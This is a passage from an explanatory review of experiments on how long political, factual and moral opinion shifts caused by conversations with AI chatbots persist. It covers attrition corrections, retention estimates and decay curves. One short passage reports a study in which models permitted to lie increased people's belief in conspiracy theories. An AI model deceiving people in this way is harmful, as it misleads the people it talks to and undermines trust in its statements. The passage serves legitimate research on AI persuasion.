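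Attrition can be a bigger problem at follow-up because the remaining effect is smaller. A 1 pp distortion in the comparison between groups would hardly matter for an immediate effect of 12.9 pp, but it would be more than half of the 1.9 pp that remained months later.

The conversation can also influence who returns, because participants have already had it when they decide whether to answer the second survey. Those who leave before random assignment don't cause this bias, because they don't yet know which conversation they would have.

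### Harmless and harmful losses

Some participants fail to return for reasons unrelated to the study. If half of the follow-up invitations land in spam folders, the people who return are a random half of each group. The estimate is still right on average, only less precise. Its confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide, so a margin of error of 2 points becomes 2.8.

Other losses change who is in the study but keep the groups alike. For example, young adults might start new jobs and stop taking surveys, equally often after a persuasive chat and after a neutral one. The comparison is still fair, but it now describes an older population. If a sample is half young and half old, and 2 pp of the effect remains among the young and 6 pp among the old, the average is 4 pp. But if all the older people return and only half of the young ones do, the follow-up shows 4.7 pp, which is correct for the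 people who returned but too high for the original sample.

Differential attrition is worse because it biases the comparison between the groups. A chatbot that argues for a policy for ten minutes may annoy some opponents so much that they decline the second survey, while the control group's chat about pets annoys no one. Suppose the persuasion has worn off completely and both groups average 50. A fifth of the persuaded group are annoyed opponents who average 30, and the rest average 55. If the annoyed opponents don't return, the persuaded group's average rises to 55 while the control group's stays at 50, so the follow-up shows a lasting effect of 5 pp that does not exist. Attrition can also make the effect look too small, for instance if supporters of the policy are bored by arguments they already accept and don't return.

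### Looking for bias

Unequal return rates are a warning sign, but even when the rates are equal, the people who return may differ between groups. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, 84% of participants returned in both the pro-Harris and the pro-Trump group. The groups could still have become politically different if Trump supporters had dropped out of one and equally many Harris supporters had dropped out of the other. The researchers therefore compared what the returning participants had said before the chat. Initial candidate preference was similar in the two groups, as were most of the more than 20 other characteristics, so the groups probably did not lose different kinds of voters.

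Such a comparison can miss people who left because of how the conversation went, since two voters with identical answers beforehand may react to it differently. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ratings that returners and non-returners gave straight after the chat. They found no sign of a problem on three of the four questions. On the fourth, about a cover-up, returners were less conspiratorial than non-returners in the debunking group but more conspiratorial in the control groups. Both differences would make the debunking chat look more effective at follow-up than it was, although one such result in four tests could be chance (p = 0.022).

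Some participants may leave out of annoyance, but the effort of chatting may drive away as many people as the disagreement does. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested AI conversations with Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election, and recorded who dropped out during the session. In the first experiment, 15% left a chat that offered arguments tailored to their claim, compared with 7% when the model rejected the claim without evidence. Versions that ran on ordinary survey pages, without a chat window, lost 4 to 7%. In the second experiment, all three chats, including a debate about cats and dogs, lost 12 to 15%.

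In the experiment on the attempted assassination of Trump, 32 people dropped out of the debunking chat, while only three dropped out of the cats-and-dogs chat, which had about half as many participants. But those who dropped out trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed, which does not suggest that hostility to chatbots drove them away.

### Weighting the people who return

Inverse probability weighting corrects for attrition by giving more weight to returning participants who resemble those who did not come back. Researchers use data from the first session to estimate each participant's probability of returning. They then weight each person who returned by 1 divided by that probability and compare the groups' weighted averages.

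Suppose 100 people in the persuaded group enjoyed the chat and 100 found it annoying. Of those who enjoyed it, 80 return and average 60. Of those who were annoyed, 40 return and average 50. The simple average of the returners is 56.7. People who enjoyed the chat had a 0.8 probability of returning, so each returner gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Annoyed people had a probability of 0.4, so each returner gets a weight of 2.5. Each group now counts as 100 people again, and the weighted average is 55. If the control group averages 52, weighting reduces the estimated effect from 4.7 to 3 percentage points.

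Weighting works only if the annoyed people who returned resemble the annoyed people who did not. If the 60 who stayed away averaged 45, the true average for the whole group is 53.5 and the effect is 1.5 pp. Weighting would still give 3 pp, because nothing in the data distinguishes these 60 from the 40 who came back.

The choice of information used to predict who returns therefore matters. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats chat with a bot that played a typical Republican, or with one that debated cats and dogs. A week later, 82% of the first group and 85% of the second returned, a difference that chance could explain. Those who returned were 41 years old on average, and those who did not were 36. The researchers predicted each person's return from their group and from characteristics measured before the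 chat, such as age and warmth towards Republicans, then used the predictions to weight the results. No weight was higher than 2.37, so no single person dominated the result. Weighting changed the estimated effect on warmth only slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 points. But because the model used nothing measured after the chat, it could not identify Democrats who stayed away because they disliked what the bot had said.

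Costello and colleagues also used the ratings people gave after the chat, and estimated the probabilities separately for the debunking and control groups. In the Kirk follow-up, weighting lowered the estimated reduction in general conspiracy belief from 3.3 to 2.3 points. The estimate would be expected to shrink if the people in the debunking group who did not return were those whose beliefs the chat had changed least.

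### Lee bounds

Weighting depends on knowing enough about why people leave. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, avoid this by giving a range for the effect instead of a single corrected figure. Suppose an experiment starts with 100 people in each group, and 80 of the treatment group and 70 of the control group return. The treated returners are 3 pp more favourable to the policy. The calculation has four steps:

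1. Assume that the persuasive chat made some people more willing to return and nobody less willing. Of the 80 treated returners, 70 would then have come back after either conversation, and the other 10 came back only because they had the persuasive one.
2. Work out what share of the treated returners these 10 make up: (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.80 = 12.5%.
3. Nobody knows which 10 they are, so first remove the 10 most favourable people. If attitudes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 pp, the average of the remaining 70 falls by 25 × 0.206 / 0.875 = 5.9 pp. (Here 0.206 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, and 0.875 is the share of people who remain.) The effect becomes 3 − 5.9 = −2.9 pp.
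4. Put those 10 people back and remove the 10 least favourable instead. The average rises by 5.9 pp, and the effect becomes 8.9 pp.

The effect on people who would have returned in either case therefore lies between −2.9 and 8.9 percentage points, and sampling error widens this range. The result is compatible with a small backlash, no effect, or an effect three times as large as observed.

The width of the bounds depends on how much the return rates differ, not on how many people drop out overall. The table shows the same calculation for other return rates, again with an observed effect of 3 pp.

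| Treatment group returning | Control group returning | Share to remove | Bounds on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 12.5% | −2.9 to 8.9 pp |
| 80% | 75% | 6.25% | −0.3 to 6.3 pp |
| 80% | 78% | 2.5% | 1.5 to 4.5 pp |
| 40% | 39% | 2.5% | 1.5 to 4.5 pp |

An experiment that loses 60% of its participants, at nearly the same rate in each group, can have much tighter bounds on the effect than one that loses 20% of one group and 30% of the other. But the first experiment's bounds describe only the 39% of people who would return whichever group they were assigned to.

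Researchers can narrow the bounds by ranking people by how much their attitudes have changed since before the chat, because these changes usually vary less than the attitudes themselves. If the standard deviation of the changes is 15 pp and the return rates are 80% and 70%, the bounds narrow to −0.5 and 6.5 pp.

If the control group returns in greater numbers, researchers remove people from that group instead. The method fails if the chat makes some people less likely to return and others more likely, because step 1 assumes that the chat affects everyone's likelihood of returning in the same direction. A persuasive chat could plausibly do both, by annoying opponents and interesting the undecided.

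In the Kirk follow-up, 85.7% of the debunking group and 81.6% of the controls returned. The difference was not statistically significant, but bounding its possible effect meant removing nearly 5% of the treated returners, or about 21 of 454 people. This moved the estimate for general conspiracy belief by more than two points in either direction, giving bounds of −5.7 and −1.1. Both bounds indicate a reduction, but the range widened to between −9.7 and 3.0 once Costello and colleagues allowed for sampling error.

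### Assuming that the missing went back

A simpler check is to fill in each missing answer with the rating the person gave before the chat, which assumes the conversation had no lasting effect on anyone who dropped out. When Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% who did not return, their estimate of how much of the shift in candidate preference persisted fell from 34% to 25%.

They describe the assumption as very conservative, but a worse case is possible. Someone annoyed by the chat may have moved away from the model's position, and filling in their rating from before the chat hides that.

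Hopkins and colleagues used the same method for people who left during the session. The effect of the tailored chat on belief in election fraud stayed at 3.7 points in their first experiment and fell from 3.6 to 2.9 in their second.

### How many people returned

The table lists return rates and checks in five follow-ups, ordered by delay.

| Study | Delay | Returned | Return by group | Result of the checks |
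|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 1 week | 924 of 1,104 (84%) | Republican bot 82%, control 85% | Weighting hardly changed the estimate |
| Costello and colleagues, Kirk | About 1 month | 872 of 1,042 (84%) | Debunking 86%, controls 82% | Signs of selective return on one question; weighting shrank the effect on general conspiracy belief |
| Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | 1,936 of 2,306 (84%) | Pro-Harris 84%, pro-Trump 84% | Persistence fell from 34% to 25% if non-returners kept no change |
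| Costello and colleagues, Trump | 2 months | 270 of 462 (58%) | Debunking 59%, controls 58% | Weighting hardly changed the estimates |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 (69%) | No difference between AI and human persuaders | The AI's advantage survived weighting and bounding |

The overall return rate is a poor guide to bias, as the two experiments by Costello and colleagues show. The Trump follow-up lost 42% of its participants, but the loss was even, and the researchers found no significant sign that people who returned had reacted differently to the chat from those who didn't. The Kirk follow-up lost only 16%, yet its result for general conspiracy belief depends on how the analysis handles the missing participants.

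Delay does not explain return rates well either, since more people came back to Hackenburg and colleagues' study after up to ten months than to the Trump follow-up after two. Even so, with 31% of participants missing, the AI's remaining effect of 1.9 pp is less certain than its advantage over humans. People returned at equal rates from the AI and human groups, which supports comparing those two, but the 1.9 pp estimate also depends on who came back from the neutral chats.

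### Losing fewer people

No analysis can fully replace the missing answers, so the best remedy is getting more people to return. A higher payment for the second survey helps most if it brings back people who would otherwise refuse, including those who disliked the chat. Both groups need the same offer, because paying one group more could cause differential attrition.

Paying everyone a large sum is expensive. Researchers can instead pick a random subsample of non-responders and pursue them intensively, with repeated reminders, phone calls and a much larger payment. Those who then answer represent all the non-responders in their group, unlike the people who return unprompted.

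In the example with return rates of 80% and 70%, suppose this effort reaches 90% of the non-responders it targets. The answers would then represent 98% of the treatment group and 97% of the control group. The Lee bounds would lie about 0.7 pp either side of the new estimate, instead of 5.9 pp. The confidence interval would still be wider than with full return, because each person in the subsample represents several others.

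Dropout is easier to handle if researchers plan the follow-up before the first session. They can tell everyone about the second survey before random assignment, collect contact details and recruit enough people to allow for dropouts. They can also ask participants how much they enjoyed the conversation, which may help predict who returns, and commit to an analysis before seeing who is missing.

It also lets them measure every outcome before the chat. Costello and colleagues could not do this for the Michigan church attack, which happened after the Kirk conversations, so they had no earlier ratings to use in place of the missing follow-up answers.

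The design of the first session can also reduce the bias that drop-out causes. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants averaged about four conversations, and the software assigned a partner separately for each one. The follow-up asked about every policy a person had discussed. When someone stayed away because an AI persuader had irritated them, the data therefore often lost their conversations with humans or their neutral chats as well. This makes drop-out less likely to remove one kind of person from only one group.

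## How much of a political shift remains after weeks or months?

About a month after a political conversation with a language model, between a quarter and just over half of the immediate effect remains. After ten months, about a seventh remains. The one-month figures come from experiments that used different models, subjects and measures of opinion, and the ten-month figure comes from a single study.

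### Up to three weeks

In the experiment with the shortest delay, most of the effect was gone within a week. Lira Luttges and colleagues had Democrats talk to GPT-4o, which played a typical Republican. Right after the chat, they felt warmer towards Republicans than the control group did, by 0.46 standard deviations. A week later the difference was 0.05, or 11% of the original, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers pooled the data with an earlier experiment, the one-week effect was 0.12, which was statistically significant but only about a quarter of the immediate effects in the two experiments (0.46 and 0.58). The remaining effect was concentrated among the most extreme partisans.

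This result is a poor guide to how long the effects of arguments last, because the researchers measured feelings about a group of people and the chatbot presented Republican views without trying to persuade anyone. Shifts in such feelings also don't always fade within a week. The Miami canvassers' effect on warmth towards transgender people lasted for three months.

Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, studied how confident people are in their political views. Participants had a three-round conversation with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about one of five subjects, including housing, immigration and the economy. The researchers randomly assigned the model to reinforce the person's view, challenge it or stay neutral. GPT-4 lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the reduction persisted in a second survey 10 to 21 days later.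 It raised confidence less reliably. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, apparently an account of the same experiment, reports no evidence that the conversations strengthened attitudes among its 1,968 participants. If so, about a third of the participants missed the second survey, because 1,293 people took part in both surveys.

People can become less confident in a view and still hold it. A voter who goes from 80% to 76% sure that rents need a legal cap still wants the cap, although they may be easier to persuade next time. Part of the asymmetry may also arise because people who start out nearly certain have little room to become more certain.

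In other experiments, chatbots have strengthened people's positions. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, supporters of either candidate became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote after talking to a chatbot on their own side. Smithsonian Magazine reported that their preference for their candidate also grew.

### Around one month

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, took the most care to stop participants from connecting the follow-up survey to the first one. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine on a seven-point scale, then chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For half of them, the model argued for the middle position, keeping support at its current level. A month later, Walter invited them to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name,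 a new layout and filler questions.

Right after the chat, the average distance from the middle position had fallen by 0.39 scale points more in the persuaded group than in the control group. Among the 70% who took the second survey 29 days later, the difference was still statistically significant. Because of the disguise, it is unlikely that people were just repeating what they thought the researcher wanted to hear.

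The control group's chatbot also discussed Ukraine, but it was instructed to leave people more confident in the opinion they already had. Some of the 0.39 points may therefore come from people in the control group becoming more attached to their existing views. The vast majority of people in both groups did not change their answer, so the average reflects shifts by a small minority.

The largest of the one-month studies, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on British adults. In the first of its three experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message by the same model, which implies that the conversation moved opinion by about 10 points. A month later, 36% of the effect remained in one set of chats and 42% in another, or roughly 4 points.

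That follow-up covers only GPT-4o. Most of the project was about making models more persuasive. Extra training raised a model's immediate effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt raised it by as much as 27%. Nobody knows whether this added effect lasts as long as the rest. If it fades faster, the most heavily optimised models would lose some of their advantage within weeks.

Views of presidential candidates moved much less than views of policies, but a similar share of the change lasted. In the presidential election experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that could search the web. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him.

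In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that about a third of the effect persisted a month later. They see this as evidence against the suspicion that the shifts were volatile and did not matter. Their figure is the 34% from the persistence regression (95% CI 23 to 44%), whereas the comparison by assignment gave 26%. The immediate gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was about 2.4 points, so between 0.6 and 0.8 of a point was left, a tiny difference between the two estimates.

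The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, but a follow-up of this size can reveal little about small effects. Right after the chats, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. More than a month later, it was 3.0 points higher (95% CI 0.4 to 5.5). The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher in the pro-Trump group right after the chats, and the later difference was 0.04 points (−2.6 to 2.6). By these point estimates, 97% of the gain for Harris lasted and 2% of the gain for Trump, but the intervals are so wide that the same percentage could well have lasted for both.

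Lin and colleagues found larger immediate effects in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential experiment. In Canada, chats raised the share intending to vote for the side the model favoured by 8 to 10 points. The follow-up covered only the American presidential experiment, so it can't show whether larger shifts in a voter's choice last longer.

Chen and colleagues found the highest retention. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to one of several conditions. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from personal experience, or a video on an unrelated subject. About two thirds answered a follow-up survey five weeks later.

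The chatbot followed advice from research on canvassing. It had instructions to listen, show compassion, answer common objections and keep each message under 60 words. In half of the chats it claimed to be Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, which made no detectable difference at either measurement.

The table shows how much of each effect remained. The first row uses the average of three five-point ratings, converted to a 0 to 100 scale. The other rows give the increase in the share of people who supported each policy.

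| Outcome | Chatbot, immediately | Chatbot, five weeks later | Chatbot retention | Video retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three ratings | 9.1 points | 5.2 points | 57% | 56% |
| Support for lower tuition fees | 15.5 pp | 6.9 pp | 45% | 45% |
| Support for government help with college costs | 9.7 pp | 3.6 pp | 37% | 48% |
| Support for the same benefits as citizens | 12.0 pp | 5.4 pp | 45% | 38% |

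(Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put the effect on support for lower tuition fees at about 13 points at first and 5 later, which would be 38%.)

Retention is higher for the average rating than for any of the shares of people in support, although the answers come from the same people. A share changes only when someone moves into or out of support. A person who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" and stays there therefore raises the average without changing the share. Someone who moves from neutral to "agree" and back again counts as a complete loss in the share.

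Given the standard errors, anywhere from roughly 40 to 75% of the shift in the average rating could have remained, so the result doesn't clearly differ from the 36 to 42% in Britain. The result also covers only one policy. Chen and colleagues later tested a newer model on the minimum wage and transgender rights as well, but measured only the immediate effects.

### Five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back the participants in their British experiments, which had run from October 2025 to May 2026. The researchers had instructed six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information. The models competed with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

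The AI had been more persuasive than every group of humans at the first measurement. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group. The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI provided. The models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters wrote 54 words per reply. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and typing speeds, the models did no better than coached debaters.

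Among the 69% of participants who returned, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% CI 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), or about 5% of its original size.

These figures do not show that human persuasion fades faster. At the top of the human interval, 1.9 pp, 26% of the effect would have survived, the same percentage as at the top of the AI interval. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for AI as for humans. They had reason to expect AI persuasion to fade faster, because the models' long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend to be less stable.

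The AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The estimate of this lead is more precise than the estimate of the AI's own remaining effect, because the experiments included many more conversations with human persuaders than neutral conversations.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and the first version of their paper does not include it. But they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects and changed only the outcome variable, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

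Repeated participation could also have made the lasting effect look smaller than it was. People could discuss the same policy in more than one experiment, so someone who had a neutral chat in one may have had a persuasive chat about that policy in another. This would make the groups more alike months later.

### Donations

A separate experiment in the same project tested whether persuasion affects how people use their money. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, decided how much of it to give to the charity. The model tried to persuade people by explaining what individual donations achieve.

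People who had talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between the model and the canvassers arose partly because more people in the model group donated and partly because its donors gave more.

Participants received another £1 at the follow-up about four and a half months later. By then, the model and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the model gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0). The best estimate is that about 10% of the original difference remained, but the data are also compatible with none or a third of it.

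A second donation is a demanding test of persistence, because people may remember the case for the charity and still find it convincing but feel that they have already done their share. The 2026 study did not measure both attitudes and donations on the same subject at follow-up, so it cannot show whether willingness to give faded faster than an opinion would have.

### The results side by side

The table lists the experiments for which retention can be calculated. Effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale unless the table gives another unit.

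| Study | What the conversation changed | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 0.46 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations | 11% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on British policies | 1 month | About 10 | About 4 | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference for Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | About 2.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 26–34% |
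| Chen and colleagues | Views on college costs for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations, AI compared with canvassers | 4.5 months | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence | 10% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on British policies | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |

After about a month, the share of a shift that remains varies much less than the shift's initial size. Conversations moved British policy views about four times as far as candidate preferences, but a third or somewhat more of each shift remained. Voters' preferences between two famous politicians thus seem hard to change, but the small shifts that do occur do not fade unusually fast.

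The figures are also close to what older research on persuasion suggested. About half the effect of newspaper op-eds remained after a month, and most of the chatbot results are slightly below that.

### The shape of the decay

The simplest assumption about decay is that an effect loses the same share of what is left every month. This is exponential decay, the pattern of a radioactive substance. If 40% remains after one month, then 40% of that 40% remains after two, and after ten months:

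retention = 0.40^10 ≈ 0.0001 = 0.01%

If the effect had kept decaying at the monthly rate found in the British study of 2025, an immediate shift of 12.9 percentage points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. Even for the participants in the 2026 study who came back after only five months, just 1% of the effect would have remained. The study found that about 14% remained. Exponential decay would leave 14% after ten months only if 82% remained after the first month, about twice what the British study found.

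Decay must therefore slow down over time, if the two British studies are comparable. One curve with this property is a power curve, where t is the delay in months:

retention = 0.40 × t^(−0.45)

On this curve, the remaining effect shrinks by about 27% each time the delay doubles, so it loses the same share between months 10 and 20 as between months 1 and 2. The formula doesn't work for the first few days, because it gives values above 100% until about day four.

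Another possibility is that most of the effect fades quickly and the rest stays:

retention = 0.14 + 0.86 × e^(−1.2t)

Here 86% of the effect halves about every 18 days, and 14% never fades. The table shows what each curve predicts.

| Months since the conversation | Exponential | Power curve | Fast-fading part plus lasting part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 19% | 14% |
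| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | 0% | 10% | 14% |

The last two curves' match with the data is not evidence for either, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and there are only two points to match. To tell them apart, researchers would need very precise measurements at other times. After three months, an effect that began at 12.9 pp would be 3.1 pp on the power curve and 2.1 pp on the other. That 1 pp difference is smaller than the margin of error in the ten-month follow-up, which was about 1.5 pp either way.

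The two figures also come from different studies. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o that lasted about nine minutes. The ten-month figure comes from conversations of about 14 minutes with six models, most of them newer than GPT-4o, on ten policies chosen for that study. Persuasion by the newer models may last longer.

The later point is uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or about 3% to 26% of the immediate effect of 12.9 pp. Instead of 0.45, the exponent of the power curve would be 1.1 if 3% of the effect remained and 0.2 if 26% remained.

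Even so, exponential decay is hard to fit to these results. For just 3% of a shift to remain after ten months, 70% would have to remain after one. All the one-month estimates are lower than that. The highest is the 57% that Chen and colleagues found after five weeks, and at that rate of decay, less than 1% would remain at ten months. Exponential decay could be right only if the shifts in the 2026 study persisted much better through the first month than those in the earlier studies. A one-month survey of the same participants could have tested this, but the study had only one follow-up.

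It would also be unsurprising if the decay slowed over time. The effect of campaign advertisements in 2000 faded fast for a few days and slowly after that, and the effect of op-eds hardly shrank between day 10 and day 30. The average decay can slow even if each shift decays exponentially, as long as some fade faster than others, because the fast ones disappear first and the average increasingly reflects the slow ones.

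### Durable or mostly gone?

The effects of conversations with a model last longer than those of political advertising. No more than a tenth of the effect of presidential advertising in 2000 remained after six weeks, whereas 26 to 57% of the effect of the conversations remained after about that long, and some was still detectable after most of a year. The conversations also have a larger initial effect than political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai estimate changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

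But the comparison with advertising favors chatbots, because a television viewer half-watches an ad for 30 seconds, whereas the participants in these experiments were taking a paid survey and spent several minutes on one subject. When people give other material the same attention, its effect lasts about as well. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the teacher's video retained as large a share of its effect as the chatbot did, and the op-eds retained about as large a share.

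Ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, about six sevenths of the AI's initial effect had disappeared. The remaining 1.9 pp is a small change on a 100-point scale, and the true figure could be below half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that all the effects decayed substantially, and suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to an AI.

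The more useful description depends on when the person has to decide. Suppose a conversation moves someone's view of a policy by 12.9 points, and 40% of the shift remains after a month. If a referendum on the policy is four weeks away, about 5 points will remain, which could matter in a close vote. If the referendum is ten months away, fewer than 2 points are likely to remain, and "mostly gone" is the better summary. A campaign that can have only one conversation with each voter would do best to hold it late, as Jerry Brown did with his advertising in 2010.

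## Do changes in factual beliefs and moral judgments last longer?

About a month after a political conversation with a model, between a quarter and just over half of the shift remains. Experiments on other subjects have reported that more of the shift lasts, and some found no sign of decay. The best known concerns conspiracy theories, which are factual claims, unlike a preference for a candidate. Others concern moral judgments, people's openness to being wrong, and their feelings about the other party's supporters.

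### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis covers only people who gave a rating above 50. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of them to a conversation in which the model tried to refute the theory by answering their evidence. The others talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes.

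Immediately after the conversation, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% CI 13.8 to 19.7). Belief had dropped below the midpoint of the scale for 27% of people in the debunking group, compared with 2% of the controls. In a second experiment, the immediate effect was 12.3 points, but there was no follow-up.

Participants in the first experiment rated the same sentence again after ten days and after two months. At two months, average belief differed by 0.03 points from its level right after the chat, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. The immediate effect was 16.8 points, so a change of 2.3 points either way would put retention between 86 and 114%. That would rule out losses close to those seen in political shifts after a month.

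This interval may not quite measure retention, which depends on the gap between the two groups. The researchers describe a statistical model with one term for the group and one for the time of measurement. If the model had no other terms, 0.03 is the average change across both groups. Belief could then have partly recovered in the debunking group while drifting down in the control group, and the average would have hidden both changes.

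In a separate check, Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. They still found an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), or 76% of the initial effect. But they applied this assumption to 14% of participants, so the check probably concerns the ten-day survey. By two months, 32% of the debunking group and 31% of the control group were missing. If all of them had returned to their original belief and everyone else had kept the full change, about 11.5 points would remain, or 68%. Even this pessimistic figure is higher than the highest political estimate after five weeks, 57%.

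The debunking also affected theories that the model had not discussed. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories at each survey. Among the theories that a person had initially rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group, a gap of 6.1 points. Regression to the mean would produce a fall like the control group's, since only high initial ratings were included. Two months later the gap was 5.3 points, or 88% of its initial size. The interval around that estimate runs from 2.3 to 8.4 points, so retention for these beliefs could be below 40%.

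### What the correction changed

By mid-June 2026, *Science*, which published the paper, had issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the editors investigate. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found two faults and reported them to the journal. Their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset.

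Costello said that none of the findings would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the site that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, but he did not say whether those experiments included a follow-up survey.

In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data, in which both experiments are smaller.

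| Number of participants | 2024 manuscript | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 774 | 748 |
| Second experiment | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |

The old sample sizes for the two experiments add up to 2,327, which does not match the old abstract. The new ones add up to 2,094, while the abstract gives 2,044, the number of people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The manuscript also reported that 631 people returned at ten days and that just under 16% dropped out. Those figures fit a sample of 748, but the manuscript's sample was 774, which would make the drop-out rate 18%.

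In the corrected abstract, the researchers still report a fall in belief of about 20% that remained two months later. They give no revised estimates for the two follow-ups, so the intervals above come from the original analysis and may change slightly. A large change is unlikely, since the researchers told *Science* that the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and size. The effect at two months would have to be about 10 points smaller than in the original analysis for retention to be 40%, as it was after a month in the British policy study.

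### Other false beliefs

Later debunking experiments add little evidence on how long such changes last. In studies after the attacks on Trump and Kirk, Costello and colleagues asked about new events at follow-up, so their results do not show whether the original beliefs stayed weaker. Hopkins and colleagues measured belief in election fraud only before and right after the conversation.

The immediate effect can vary widely even on a single subject. In the election experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, as in the 2024 study, participants rated their confidence in a one-sentence summary of their own claim, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it. Confidence fell by 4.4 points more than after a chat about cats and dogs. In the 2024 study, the effect was 10.6 points among people whose chosen theory was fraud in the 2020 election. Hopkins and colleagues recruited only Republicans, shortly before the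 2024 election, which may explain part of the difference. If the immediate effect differs this much between samples, retention may differ too.

Another experiment tested 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this belief compared with two control conditions. Participants who had disliked Jews also became more favourable towards them. ADL describes the reduction as durable, but the abstract gives no figure for a later date.

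Models can also push factual beliefs in the wrong direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models with permission to lie could raise belief as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase. A new factual belief can therefore disappear quickly if someone challenges it, and the two-month result may depend partly on how rarely participants met new arguments for their old theory.

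### Moral judgments

The claim that moral shifts grow over time comes from a study by Teng and colleagues. Participants in Hong Kong judged eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and talked to a chatbot for five minutes after each judgment. The chatbot tried to change their judgment in four of the conversations and discussed something neutral in the other four. Participants rated the same wrong again after each conversation, and all eight again two weeks later.

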